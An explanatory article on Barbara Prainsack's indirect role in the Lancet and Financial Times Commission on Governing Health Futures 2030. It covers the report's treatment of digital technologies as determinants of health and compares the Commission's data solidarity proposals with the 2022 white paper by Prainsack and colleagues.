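# Barbara Prainsack and the Lancet and Financial Times Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030

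## The Commission and Prainsack's part in it

The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030 was an international group of health officials, academics and technology specialists. From 2019 to 2021, its members studied how governments should steer digital technology to improve people's health. They published their report, "Growing up in a digital world", in the medical journal The Lancet on October 24, 2021. In the report, they treated digital technologies as determinants of health, meaning conditions outside medical care, such as income or schooling, that affect people's health. They also called for "data solidarity", an approach that would protect individual rights while putting health data to public use.

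Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, was not a member of the Commission, but the commissioners took their definition of solidarity from an article she had co-written. A year after the report came out, she and four colleagues used some funding from the Commission to develop data solidarity into a detailed proposal.

### Remit, members and money

The Lancet and the Financial Times set up the Commission in October 2019. The Commission described its subject on its website as the convergence of digital health, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies with universal health coverage. Digital health ranges from fitness apps to electronic patient records. Universal health coverage means that everyone can get the health services they need without financial hardship, which United Nations member states aim to achieve by 2030. The commissioners were to examine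 existing policies, identify those most likely to improve health where resources are scarce, and make recommendations on governance.

The commissioners gave special attention to people aged 25 and under. In their report, *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030*, Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues (2021) explained that this was partly because young people generally use digital technology most and so encounter its harms first. Health early in life also affects health decades later. The commissioners regarded the safety of children and young people as a test of how a society treats its most vulnerable members. By their figures, almost 40% of the world's population, or 3.3 billion people, will be under 25 in 2030.

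Ilona Kickbusch, of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, and Anurag Agrawal, of the Institute of Genomics and Integrative Biology in Delhi, co-chaired the Commission. The 17 commissioners came from international bodies, universities, charities and government agencies. They included Soumya Swaminathan of the World Health Organization, Andrew Wyckoff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the sociologist Deborah Lupton and Nanjira Sambuli, an independent policy analyst in Nairobi. The report has 20 authors, one more than the chairs and commissioners combined. The additional author appears to be Dario Piselli, a researcher at the Graduate Institute who, like the two chairs, declared Commission funding.

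After their first meeting the members split into three working groups, on data, on countries' readiness for digital health, and on governance. They had planned four meetings in person, but the COVID-19 pandemic moved much of the work online. The Financial Times organised consultations with companies. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, ran a poll for the Commission in late 2020 that drew 23,435 respondents from 176 countries, 95% of them in low-income and middle-income countries. Respondents worried most about inaccurate health information, ahead of privacy. Kickbusch and colleagues conceded that a digital poll cannot reach young people who have no connection.

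Five organisations paid for the work: the Botnar Foundation, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation, and the German development agency GIZ. Two of them also had staff among the authors, Miranda Wolpert of Wellcome and Michael Adelhardt of GIZ.

### Barbara Prainsack

Prainsack studies solidarity, above all in medicine. She examines when people accept some burden to help one another, and how such help becomes law or policy. With the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, she wrote a 2011 study of the concept for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, and the book *Solidarity in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2017). According to her University of Vienna staff page, *Univ. Prof. Dr. Barbara Prainsack*, she has been a professor there since 2017, after four years as a professor at King's College London. She directs the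 university's Centre for the Study of Contemporary Solidarity and has co-directed the Vienna Center for Advanced Studies since 2025. She has belonged to Austria's national bioethics commission since 2009. Her most prominent policy post is on the European Commission's ethics advisory board, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which she joined in 2017 and has chaired since 2022. Euro-CASE, an association of European engineering academies, lists another book, *States of Solidarity*, as forthcoming with Oxford University Press.

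None of these posts was on the Lancet and Financial Times Commission. Prainsack is not among the report's 20 authors, the nine secretariat staff who supported the commissioners, or the people thanked in the acknowledgements. Kickbusch and colleagues thank by name 11 peer reviewers, nine contributors of background papers, and three outside experts who advised on data governance (Nick Couldry, Ulises Mejias and Astha Kapoor). Anyone who had formally advised the Commission on health data would probably be named there too.

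A smaller role is harder to rule out. The commissioners thank the participants in several consultations only as groups, so Prainsack could have attended one without being named in the report. No document examined here shows that she did.

### What the commissioners took from her work

Prainsack's part in the report itself is limited to its reference list, where four of the 389 references carry her name. The report cites three of them close together in a short passage on solidarity and health data, and the fourth later, in a discussion of institutions that look after data. Her name does not appear in the main text because The Lancet numbers its references.

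Kickbusch and the other commissioners based their recommendations on five values from the World Health Organization's "Health for All" programme: democracy, equity, solidarity, inclusion and human rights. They considered solidarity particularly important for understanding how digital technology affects health. Citing a 2016 article by Prainsack and Buyx in *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*, they defined it as "an enacted commitment to carry the costs" of assisting others in whom people recognise a relevant similarity, whether those costs are financial, social, emotional or of some other kind.

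Suppose a nurse has Saturday off and a colleague's small son falls ill. The nurse, who has a small daughter, takes over the colleague's shift. Her commitment is "enacted" because she does more than sympathise. She gives up her Saturday because she recognises that she and her colleague are alike in juggling hospital rotas and young children. They may differ in pay, age and politics, but those differences don't decide what she does in this situation.

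In *Data Solidarity*, the white paper that followed the report, Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues (2022) point out that the similarity people "recognise" need not exist objectively. People learn to see certain characteristics in themselves and in others, and public debate supplies many of the categories. A nurse who had learned to regard agency staff as outsiders might not have given up her Saturday for one of them, even one with a sick child. So the definition leaves open who will count as similar, and that can change.

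It also allows single acts to grow into institutions. If the ward adopted a rule that gave parents of sick children priority for shift swaps, the help would no longer depend on one nurse's goodwill. Universal health coverage works the same way for a whole country. People who are well help pay for the care of people who are ill, and they all share the risk of falling ill. Kickbusch and colleagues also make this connection when they describe universal health coverage as a social contract based on solidarity. However, that half of their sentence is based on a statement Kickbusch made at the United Nations in 2019, and only the definition comes from Prainsack and Buyx.

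The commissioners' next sentence, based on Prainsack's 2018 article "The 'We' in the 'Me'", is about social contracts of this kind, which give weight to both personal and collective needs and direct action to where the two overlap. On the nurse's ward, for example, a rule on shift swaps helps the colleague this week and may help the nurse next month, when her own daughter has a fever. Here nobody has to choose between self-interest and the common good. The white paper later made the point more firmly, describing the two as complementary while accepting that individual rights and collective goods sometimes conflict.

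Prainsack's 2019 article "Logged out" supports a more contentious claim. Many governments introduced contact-tracing apps during the pandemic, and arguments over them often set privacy against public health. Kickbusch and colleagues thought this a misleading choice. They cite Prainsack when they argue that treating health data as a purely individual matter overemphasises the idea that each person owns their data. They also warned, citing other sources, that badly designed data collection during the pandemic had put privacy and other rights at real risk.

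The fourth reference, a 2020 paper in the *Medical Law Review* by Aisling McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack, is the source of the most practical of the four borrowings. The commissioners suggested that health care and research organisations might set up bodies to look after health data, with powers to mitigate harm. Such a body could offer redress to people who make a plausible case that the use of data did them "substantial and undue harm", and keep track of the harms that people report. The commissioners wrote only that establishing these bodies "might become important". Prainsack had co-written about a harm mitigation body before the report appeared, and the idea was again a central element of her group's proposal in 2022.

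There may be a fifth, indirect link. In a sentence about patients who generate and share their own data, the commissioners cite a 2012 report on personalised medicine from the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations. Prainsack was one of three leaders of the foundation's "Forward Look" project on personalised medicine in 2011 and 2012, according to the University of Vienna. The 2012 report probably came out of that project, but the commissioners name only the foundation in their reference.

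It is less clear how much she contributed to the term "data solidarity" itself. Kickbusch and colleagues define it in their glossary without citing anyone. Their references show that they used her account of solidarity and her arguments on ownership and redress in the passages where they developed the idea, but not that she proposed it to them.

### The papers of 2022

Prainsack's documented dealings with the Commission begin after its report. In November 2022 *The Lancet Digital Health*, a sister journal of *The Lancet*, published *Data solidarity*, a two-page comment by Prainsack, Seliem El-Sayed, Nikolaus Forgó, Łukasz Szoszkiewicz and Philipp Baumer. El-Sayed and Baumer worked in Prainsack's department in Vienna, Forgó worked at a research platform on digital practices in the same city, and Szoszkiewicz taught law in Poznań. *Data solidarity* opens with a quotation from the report on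 business models that extract data and concentrate power, then outlines how society could share the benefits and burdens of data use. Prainsack is the first and corresponding author. The five thank the Commission for paying for research assistance.

The same five people published the 60-page white paper in December 2022. In the acknowledgements, Prainsack and colleagues thank the Commission for "giving us the opportunity to write this paper", for inspiration and feedback, and for an unspecified sum for research assistance. The quoted phrase suggests an invitation, or at least an offer of support, though they never call the paper commissioned. They also credit the University of Vienna's Research Platform Governance of Digital Practices with making the work possible, so the Commission was not its only backer.

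Near the end of the white paper, just after a sentence on the Lancet report, the authors hope to strengthen an agenda "set by the European Commission". This looks like a slip for the Lancet and Financial Times Commission, whose agenda they have been discussing, but it could mislead a reader about the paper's origins. The acknowledgements mention no support from the European Commission.

The commissioners had used papers that Prainsack published between 2016 and 2020. Her group in turn adopted the report's argument that public purpose should drive digital health, and its notion of digital determinants of health, but took their account of solidarity from her earlier books with Buyx. In 2023 Prainsack and Kickbusch, one of the Commission's chairs, published *Against data individualism*, which argued for data solidarity in the planned international agreement on pandemics.

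## The report's case that digital technologies are determinants of health

Kickbusch and colleagues called digital technology a determinant of health. In their account, it affects health directly, indirectly through other determinants, and through people's access to it and skill in using it. This view makes broadband, advertising and schooling matters for health policy too, whereas health ministries could regulate a set of medical tools much as they regulate scanners and drugs.

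### How technology affects health

Digital technologies affect health directly through health care and self-monitoring. An online consultation may determine whether someone who lives hours from a clinic sees a doctor that month, though health services had often resisted offering them until the pandemic left little choice. Self-monitoring is common. In the Commission's UNICEF poll, 88% of respondents used some digital technology for their health, most often to get fitter. As an example of direct harm, the commissioners pointed to schemes that let governments consult medical records when they assess welfare claims, which might deter vulnerable people from seeking care.

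Digital technologies can affect health indirectly, by changing the commercial, social and environmental conditions that shape it. By 2021, half of the world's advertising money went on online adverts. A teenager who has never opened a health app may still see promotions for unhealthy products on platforms that also collect data about her, and those promotions may change what she eats. False claims about vaccines do harm by reducing people's trust in health services. Satellite data can give early warning of air pollution, but digital systems also speed up the commodity trading that puts pressure on ecosystems.

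Access and digital literacy (the ability to use technology and understand its risks) matter even when the technology does no harm. When countries took bookings for COVID-19 vaccines online, people without an internet connection risked missing out. Almost everyone lived within reach of mobile broadband by then, yet only about half used the internet. Kickbusch and colleagues attributed the gap to cost, poor coverage, lack of skills and a shortage of relevant content. Worldwide, a third of children and young people had internet access at home, but only 5% did in West and Central Africa.

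The report discusses artificial intelligence throughout, mostly as software that predicts or classifies, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of disease. The commissioners wanted these programs to fit into clinicians' daily work and be transparent enough for clinicians to understand. They also warned against assuming that a program that can sort patients by risk can also choose their treatment. Bias was their main worry. Genetic databases, for example, contain far fewer variants from Africa and India than from Europe, which holds back treatments tailored to people's genes.

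The report came out a year before ChatGPT, and part of its discussion of AI is now out of date. The commissioners thought mainly about tools that a health system chooses to adopt. In *Assessing Digital Determinants of Health and Their Impact* (2026), a study of Catalonia's health system, Cano, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues describe health professionals who use general-purpose AI tools because their employers offer no approved ones. The individual doctor or nurse may then be responsible for confidentiality and errors.

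### The evidence in the report

These claims need different amounts of proof. If a clinic takes bookings only online, people who are offline can't book, and showing this doesn't require a trial. The advertising claim is harder to prove because each step, from advert to diet and from diet to disease, needs its own evidence.

One of the report's graphs plots child mortality against internet use, country by country. Children under five die most often where the fewest people are online. The graph also marks each country's income group, and poor countries tend to have both high child mortality and low internet use, so poverty could explain the whole pattern. The graph shows only a correlation, which is how Kickbusch and colleagues described it.

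The commissioners also acknowledged the limits of the research on young people. Studies of internet and social media use had found both good and bad effects on mental health and social ties, and researchers still disagreed about them. Evidence on wider harms, such as those from mass data collection, came mostly from the social sciences rather than medicine. Very little was known about long-term effects, or about children with hardly any digital access.

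To fill the gap, the commissioners proposed following young people in several countries over a number of years. Some effects may build up too slowly for a one-off survey to detect. A single survey also can't show whether loneliness leads teenagers to spend more time online or time online makes them lonely. The commissioners left the study's focus, methods and partners to be decided later.

The commission's wording became less cautious over the course of the report. Early on, it wrote that the digital ecosystem "might already constitute a determinant" of young people's health. In the recommendations, it called digital technologies "crucial determinants of health", although the report presents no new causal evidence between the two statements.

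### African health strategies and G7 aid

The commissioners also researched how governments and donors were treating digital health. In one analysis they reviewed the national digital health strategies of ten African countries with very young populations, where the share of people under 25 ranged from 60% in Liberia to 69% in Niger. The team did the research in the third quarter of 2020, starting from a World Health Organization (WHO) directory, and interviewed experts from the ten countries about obstacles to putting the strategies into practice. *A Review of Digital Health Strategies in 10 Countries With Young Populations* (Holly, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account.

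All ten countries made child health a priority in their general health strategies, but none of their digital strategies specifically considered children and young people in the use of digital technology or the management of health data. None mentioned risks to them from digital transformations, or any role for them in drafting or monitoring the strategy. Eight of the digital strategies named equity as a core principle, but only those of Malawi and Uganda set out an approach based on human rights. Only Tanzania's included a commitment to explore emerging technologies such as AI.

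A shared template may partly explain this. Nine of the ten governments drew heavily on a 2013 toolkit from WHO and the International Telecommunication Union, and Holly and colleagues note that existing global guidance included no specific request for countries to reflect children's needs and views. Health ministries or agencies, which don't control online platforms or schools, also led all ten strategies. So the review supports the commissioners' complaint that governments treat digital health too narrowly. It can't show that any child's health suffered, and the commissioners cautioned that what a government does may differ from its written strategy.

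In the other analysis, they estimated how much aid goes into digital technology. Donors report their projects to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but the OECD has no marker for digital spending. The researchers therefore used machine learning to relabel projects from the donors' descriptions. They covered aid that governments in the G7 group of rich democracies gave directly to other countries (bilateral aid) in 2016–18.

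The seven countries gave about $95 billion a year. About 1.4% of this, $1.31 billion, went to projects that involved digital technology. Health-related projects received $424 million of the digital money, including $157 million for projects that benefited children or young people, among others. The United States supplied two-thirds of the digital health money. Germany, whose development agency helped fund the Commission, gave the second-largest amount to digital projects overall, $196 million, but only about $2 million of that was related to health.

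Kickbusch and colleagues thought these figures were probably too low, since the method depends on how donors describe their projects. It would miss a clinic project that includes new computers but doesn't mention them. Kickbusch and colleagues gave no error rate for the relabelling, so the gaps between donors may partly reflect differences in these descriptions. The amounts are also out of date, since the OECD recorded a 9% fall in total aid in 2024 and projected a further fall of 9–17% for 2025.

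### Recommendations and deadlines

The commissioners grouped their recommendations into four action areas, one of which is data solidarity. The table gives the dated recommendations to governments in the other three.

| Action area | By | Governments should |
|---|---|---|
| Determinants of health | 2023 | Update research and innovation policy to shape new digital health markets and counter the growing power of big technology companies |
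| | 2030 | Close all digital and health divides, with affordable and safe internet access for everyone |
| Public trust | 2025 | Adopt national strategies on health and digital rights, which protect children online, train people to look after health data, and promote strong transparency and accountability requirements for AI in health |
| | 2030 | Give regions and cities a role in governing digital health, and run large programmes to teach civic and digital health literacy |
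| Investment in health systems | 2025 | Improve national digital health strategies, with a check of the country's readiness, rules for health data and a costed investment plan |
| | 2030 | Set up permanent digital training for health workers |

The commissioners said that rules for AI should cover whether people can understand how a system reached its result, whether it is fair, whether it is safe for patients, and whether anyone has validated it for the intended use. They didn't say how accurate a system must be or who should check. They noted that many principles already existed, citing a 2019 review that had found 84 documents on AI ethics. WHO had since added six principles for health.

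The long-term study of young people has no deadline except the general target of 2030. Governments were to rewrite their innovation policies by 2023, long before such a study could report anything, so the commissioners evidently didn't think governments should wait for the results.

### What precaution can justify

Kickbusch and colleagues gave precaution as their reason. In public health, this means that officials may act against a serious threat before researchers have settled how large it is. They first argued against delaying an analysis of technology and health until more data arrived, and in the next sentence they called for precaution in governing technology. The second step is much bigger, because restricting a product on incomplete evidence requires a special principle, whereas studying a possible harm does not.

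Precaution is most convincing when the possible harm is serious and the safeguard takes little time or money or is easy to reverse. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients by urgency. Testing it on the hospital's own past records takes some time and money, but if the hospital skips the test and the software is biased, some patients may wait too long for treatment. A regulator can reasonably require the test without proof that this particular product is harmful. It can also reasonably limit the collection of children's data without proof of harm, because the data is hard to take back once companies have shared it.

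The case for universal internet access is different, because precaution is little help when there are risks on both sides. The commissioners put the number of people aged 25 or under who were offline at 2.2 billion. Connecting them would give them access to health information and schooling, but would also expose them to the advertising, abuse and data collection that the report warns about. The commissioners sensibly asked for access to be "safe" and "meaningful", but a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on cables and how much on safeguards. That decision depends on the size of the benefits and harms, and the commissioners lacked evidence on this.

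Precaution can be a reason to spend less on digital health. Kickbusch and colleagues cited a WHO warning that health systems adopt digital tools without examining the evidence, and may take money from non-digital approaches that work better. They also conceded that there was still little evidence on "best buys", the digital investments that give the most for the money. They advised putting disease prevention and surveillance first because the software is usually cheap.

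### Research since the report

Both of the Commission's chairs, several other commissioners and Prainsack co-wrote the largest later study of digital determinants, *A scoping review and expert consensus on digital determinants of health* (van Kessel, Seghers and colleagues, 2024). The study reviewed 204 publications and listed 127 determinants that had emerged or changed as society went digital: 37 digital, 33 social, 33 commercial and economic, and 24 political. Of the study's 54 authors and contributors, 35 completed a first round of rating each determinant's urgency and 32 completed a second. They judged 30 determinants highly urgent, including internet access, digital literacy and the validation of AI.

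Van Kessel and colleagues define a digital determinant as any factor tied to the digital world that "can directly or indirectly influence health or well-being". The word "can" means that a factor qualifies if an influence is possible, whether or not anyone has measured it. The definition covers cyberbullying as well as "enterprise architecture", the way an organisation plans its processes and information systems. Calling something a determinant in this sense is a reason to investigate it and perhaps to take precautions, but does not establish that it makes people ill.

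Some entries on the list have better evidence. Van Kessel and colleagues cite research that linked more screen time at age one to delays in communication and problem-solving at ages two and four. The screen time came before the delays, which is the advantage the commissioners saw in long-term studies. But families who use screens more may differ in other ways that affect a child's development.

Trials could separate these explanations, but they often omit digital determinants. *The inclusion and impact of digital determinants of health*, a 2025 systematic review, assessed 19 studies of digital nutrition programmes for adolescents against nine criteria, such as affordability, digital literacy and accessibility. The studies addressed about 30% of the criteria, and none addressed all nine. If a trial doesn't report whether participants could afford the data to use an app, its results can't show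 how much affordability mattered.

The Catalan study, published in October 2026, used the same list of 127 determinants. Cano and colleagues asked 43 local experts to rate them and got second-round answers from 31. The experts rated 20 as highly important, and 17 of those were also among the 30 in the earlier study. This shows a fair amount of agreement about priorities among people who mostly work in or study health care. Neither panel put any commercial or economic determinants in its top group, even though the power of technology companies was one of the Commission's main concerns. Cano and colleagues suggest that their experts may have favoured problems that health planners can act on, and acknowledge that few panellists came from business or politics.

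The evidence has improved less than the amount of research would suggest. Researchers now have a widely used definition, a long list of factors and two expert rankings, but still know little about how much most of these factors change anyone's health. Cano and colleagues report that researchers rarely assess the effects systematically and mostly study individuals rather than systems such as data governance. Citing a 2026 review by Duric and colleagues, they add that researchers still do not agree on the definition or on whether digital determinants are new.

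Cano and colleagues believe that some digital determinants of health are new, because AI validation and the accuracy of algorithms have no clear equivalent before the digital age. This is debatable, since patients depended on accurate laboratory tests long before anyone used AI. Other findings from Catalonia look like old inequalities in a new setting. Almost everyone there has access to a mobile phone, but older people, particularly in rural areas, use the public health system's online portal less. Age and distance already affected access to care. Cano and colleagues want health systems to monitor digital factors routinely and to check how a new service is likely to affect inequality before launching it. A health service that moved its bookings online could then record who stopped making appointments and what happened to their health, which a panel of experts could not determine.

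## Data solidarity in the report and in Prainsack's version

The remaining action area in the report is data solidarity. Kickbusch and colleagues defined it as aiming to build "a culture of data justice and equity", in addition to supporting individual rights and public use. They meant it to cover the collection, use and sharing of hospital records and of what they called "data for health", such as shopping or location data that could help a health authority or an insurer make decisions.

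The commissioners gave the approach three components: people should have more control over their own data, the value of data should serve the public good, and society should resist data extraction, in which powerful companies or states gather data from people who have little say. Prainsack and her four co-authors shared these aims in their 2022 white paper, but put more emphasis on collective control and wrote much more about what should happen when data use harms someone.

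### The commissioners' plan

Kickbusch and colleagues wanted to begin by separating public from private interests in the use of data. Their example was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets organisations process some personal data without consent for public health reasons.

The commissioners next proposed an international taxonomy of health data, a shared set of categories with different levels of protection and different rules on sharing. National laws differ. The GDPR emphasises privacy, for example, while China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law gives the government more power to centralise data. The commissioners suggested two ways to define the categories. One would separate health data proper from data for health. The other, which follows a 2020 proposal by Snower, Twomey and Farrell, would sort data by whether it is official, belongs to a group, or concerns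 a person without needing official authentication.

By 2023, governments were to work under the World Health Organization, with companies and civil society, to agree on the taxonomy. They were also to agree by then on global rules for sharing health data and on technical standards that let one health system read another's records. The commissioners stressed sharing data in emergencies because the pandemic had exposed the limits of the existing International Health Regulations.

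The commission wanted every country to have data institutions, such as data trusts and data cooperatives, by 2030. In a trust, independent stewards pool data from several sources and decide who may use it, on what terms and for whose benefit. In a cooperative, the people who pool their data keep control of it and decide how to share the benefits. For example, if residents of a polluted district recorded their asthma attacks and the air quality in their streets, a trust's stewards could let a university study the records and refuse access to an insurer. In a cooperative, the residents would decide who gets access.

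Kickbusch and colleagues reported arguments that people who pool their data rights can bargain better with technology companies, and they wanted the new institutions to offer redress for misuse. They asked every country to set up these institutions within nine years, though none had a long record. They admitted that the evidence was still poor but said the first signs were encouraging. They also wanted the United Nations to promote a "digital commons", in which communities govern shared data together, but set no separate deadline for this.

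### Why consent isn't enough

Consent is the main legal basis for using personal data in many countries. Prainsack and colleagues wanted individuals to keep meaningful control over their data, for instance in medicine and insurance, but gave several reasons why consent falls short. People who have to agree to something several times a day stop paying attention, and nobody can reasonably read all the terms of service. Some people can't refuse because they need a service that requires consent. In practice, the right to control one's data also becomes a duty, which puts people who can't fully exercise that right at a disadvantage.

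Better consent forms might ease these problems, but they can't address the effects of one person's data on other people. If a lender learns that people who buy sports goods online are more likely to default on their mortgages, it can turn down any applicant who buys running shoes, including people whose data wasn't used to find the pattern. The analysis didn't require those people's consent, so nobody asked for it.

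The example also explains why Prainsack and her colleagues concluded in the white paper that the risk depends mainly on how and why someone uses data, rather than on its type. Many laws give special protection to sensitive types, such as data on health or sexual orientation. A record of a shoe purchase looks harmless by comparison. Even data that doesn't come from people can hurt them, as when insurers use measurements of toxins in an area to discriminate against its residents.

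They are right that rules based on types of data leave gaps. But such rules are easier to apply, because a regulator can recognise a medical record before anyone has used it. With a rule based on uses, somebody has to predict what a company will do with the data and check later that it did nothing else.

### The three pillars

Prainsack had already outlined the scheme's three pillars in *Solidarity-based data governance* (2021): supporting valuable uses of data, preventing and mitigating harm, and returning some of the profits to the public.

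She argued for the first pillar on the grounds that companies often find it easier to use sensitive data than universities and public hospitals do. In the white paper, she and her colleagues pointed to Findata, a Finnish authority that decides on requests to use health and social data. Researchers used to apply separately to every organisation that held the data they needed. Findata was meant to gather the data, anonymise it and issue a single permit. Prainsack and her colleagues liked the idea but criticised the long waits, fees of €250 to €3,000, and the equal treatment of commercial and non-profit applicants. They also wanted Findata to publish its criteria for judging public value.

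Under the second pillar, governments would ban the most harmful uses, with fines large enough to deter big corporations. Some harm would still occur, and courts often can't help. The mortgage applicant with the running shoes may be unable to find out which company's data led to her rejection, and perhaps nobody broke the law. She could take her case to a harm mitigation body, which wouldn't require her to prove wrongdoing or a direct cause. If she had lost money and found no help elsewhere, it could pay her. Regulators and data users could learn from its record of complaints where things were going wrong. Organisations that control data would pay for this with a percentage of their profits or, if they are non-profits, of their funding.

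The model is Vienna's patient advocacy office. When a patient suspects a treatment error, the office requests the files, its lawyers review them, and it tries to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, or if nobody can sufficiently prove malpractice, it can pay the patient up to €100,000. Several complaints about the same doctor within a short time also alert the office to a wider problem. However, the office has trouble getting some powerful institutions to cooperate, including the Viennese Medical Chamber. Other Austrian states pay at most €20,000.

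The comparison has limits, because a patient knows which hospital treated her, while a rejected borrower may never learn that data played a part in the rejection. A body that waits for complaints would miss such cases. Prainsack and colleagues acknowledge that harm can go unseen for long periods, and they recommend stronger protection for whistle-blowers partly for this reason. Independence is another difficulty, because they describe harm mitigation bodies as independent yet would let multinational companies set up their own.

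For the third pillar, Prainsack and colleagues considered taxes on data or its use, and agreements like those in which mining companies share benefits with nearby communities. The money could pay for harm mitigation bodies or help close digital divides. Both options are hard to put into practice because companies can move data across borders, which makes it difficult to decide where to tax it, and data companies have no obvious equivalent of the communities near a mine. Prainsack and colleagues would exempt individuals and smaller firms from a tax on data use. They firmly rejected paying people for their data, because the poor would then trade their privacy for services.

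### Four types of data use

Prainsack and colleagues sort data uses into four types by public value and risk to decide which rules apply. They say harm mitigation should be available for all four.

| Type | Public value | Risk | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | Support it with public money or lighter rules | A hospital reuses de-identified urine samples to study disease |
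| B | Low | Low | Allow it, but share any commercial profits with the public | A clothing company tailors adverts to customers' tastes |
| C | High | High | Stop it unless the risk falls to an acceptable level | A charity studies former members of organised crime to learn what keeps people from reporting financial crimes |
| D | Low | High | Ban it, with severe fines | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hateful content more active |

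The white paper defines public value as clear benefit to many people, society or future generations without significant undue harm to anyone. Taken literally, this definition would leave Type C almost empty, because a use that is likely to do serious harm couldn't have high public value. The table works better if "public value" there means only the expected benefit.

Another of their examples is a public transport company that uses detailed location data to learn when to run more trains. This could benefit many passengers, but the company could also use the findings to raise fares at the busiest times, which would hurt people on low incomes who have no other way to travel. Because the project has high value and high risk, it is Type C and may not go ahead as planned.

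Now suppose the company commits never to use the data to set fares. It can still run more trains when people need them, so the benefit is unchanged and the main risk is gone. By the table's criteria, the project now has high value and low risk, which makes it Type A. However, Prainsack and colleagues write that a Type C use becomes Type B once the risk is acceptable. This is probably a slip, but classifying the project as Type B would deny it the public support it would qualify for as Type A, and the company would owe the public a share of any profits.

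Type B would be correct only if the safeguard also removed most of the benefit, for instance by blurring the location data so much that the company could no longer tell which trains were full. In their comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Prainsack and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring lower risk without naming the resulting type. The University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025) gives the same basic rule, that high-benefit, high-risk uses need a meaningful reduction in risk.

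### Where the two versions part

The report and the white paper conflict most clearly over types of data. The commissioners' taxonomy would vary protection by category of data, while the white paper calls on regulators to move away from categories. In the white paper, for example, a public health body that studies supermarket sales to improve school meals deserves support (Type A), and a clothing company that uses purchase records for advertising should share its profits (Type B). A taxonomy that put all shopping records in one category would treat both uses the same way.

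The commissioners did consider how data are used, since they began with the difference between public and private interests. They needed categories of data partly to help health systems exchange records. Kickbusch, one of the commission's chairs, has since co-written *Data solidarity: Operationalising public value through a digital tool* (El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack, 2025), which proposes giving priority to uses of data over types. The 2021 recommendation still conflicts with the white paper, but Kickbusch and Prainsack no longer appear to disagree on this point.

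On individual control, the two versions differ mostly in emphasis. The commissioners put it first among their components, but also warned that stressing it too much creates problematic expectations when people's digital skills vary so widely. Prainsack and colleagues kept consent and added collective control. They also proposed that nations, communities or commons should own data collectively, with the right to sell or destroy it, which went further than anything the commissioners recommended on ownership.

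The commissioners' position on cooperatives would conflict with Prainsack's only if a cooperative paid its members for their data. The commissioners left members free to decide how to share the benefits, whereas Prainsack and colleagues ruled out such payments. The commissioners recommended cooperatives alongside trusts. Prainsack warned in 2021 about cooperative approaches that foster "exclusive or even elitist forms of in-group solidarity". For example, well-connected patients might negotiate cheap access to a new drug for their own members and leave everyone else with the same disease to pay full price. Her warning was limited to cooperatives of this kind, and the white paper supports data trusts that bargain for their members much as trade unions do.

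The white paper also has a broader scope, covering data use of every kind, while the commissioners wrote about data that bears on health. Both groups wanted fairer taxes on digital business, but the commissioners dealt with this under another action area, while Prainsack and colleagues made it part of data solidarity.

### Who judges public value

Everything in the table depends on a judgement of value and risk. Prainsack and colleagues left open who should make that judgement, but they suggested that large businesses should have to supply more detailed evidence than small firms or public institutions.

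The white paper also gives an example of how hard the judgement can be. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, announced a project with a London hospital trust to build an app to help doctors manage acute kidney injury. DeepMind received millions of patient records. Critics worried that it might train other models with them, or that its parent company might link them to Google products. The white paper doesn't assign the project to a type, on the grounds that this would take a more detailed assessment.

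Their group in Vienna built a tool for such assessments, the Public Value Assessment Tool, or PLUTO. According to the University of Vienna's *Data Solidarity Project*, the team launched it online in October 2023 for anyone to use, including businesses, public bodies and patients.

A user of PLUTO starts with one use of data and fills in a questionnaire, which had 21 questions in four categories at the end of 2023, according to the University of Vienna's *PLUTO* (2023). The University of Vienna's *PLUTO/PubVal* explains that the developers judge public value by how lasting the benefits are, whether they meet future needs and who receives them. They also consider how severe the possible harm is, whether anyone checks the risks before and during the project, and how quickly someone could put any harm right.

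Each answer has a fixed weight, which the developers explain in an appendix published by the University of Vienna. Answers about benefits are scored on a vertical axis and answers about risks on a horizontal one. More benefit or less risk raises the public value score. The transport company would gain points for running more trains and lose some for the risk of higher fares. If it ruled out the fare rises and filled in the questionnaire again, its risk score should fall while its benefit score stayed the same, which the table implies is a move from Type C to Type A.

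In *PLUTO*, Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) describe how the team developed the tool and what its first users thought of it. The published version, *Pluto*, lists converting qualitative judgements into numbers among the main challenges. The team revised the tool in September 2025 after further evaluations. The University of Vienna's *Update and redesign of PLUTO* (2025) announces a clearer layout, easier navigation and more ways to give feedback. These changes should make PLUTO easier to use, but a regulator would also need to know whether two people assessing the same project reach similar scores.

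Even a consistent score would depend on a choice of values. The weights determine how much harm to a few people can offset a benefit to many, and reasonable people will disagree about that. The developers publish the weights and their reasons for them, so critics can at least see what they are disputing. The developers accept that no single tool can settle the public value of a data use.

Another problem is that the answers come from whoever fills in the form. A company assessing its own project has a reason to be generous, and members of the public may not know enough to answer. *PLUTO* (El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues, 2023) advises citizens in that position to ask the organisation that wants their data, which has an interest in a favourable answer. To ban or tax data uses based on such scores, governments would need an authority to verify the answers and set the limits. In the transport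 case, the authority would have to judge whether a promise about fares was enough, and check a year later that the company had kept it.

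## How the report and data solidarity were received

Most of the early praise for the report came from people who had helped to produce it. In an accompanying editorial, *Can digital technologies improve health?* (2021), *The Lancet*'s editors called data solidarity "a radical new approach to health data". They agreed with the commissioners that technology would not bring fair benefits without "a fundamental redistribution of power and agency". But *The Lancet* had helped to set up the Commission. According to the Commission's website, the journal's editors supported the commissioners and published the report after peer review. The Financial Times's coverage of the Commission's themes was no more independent.

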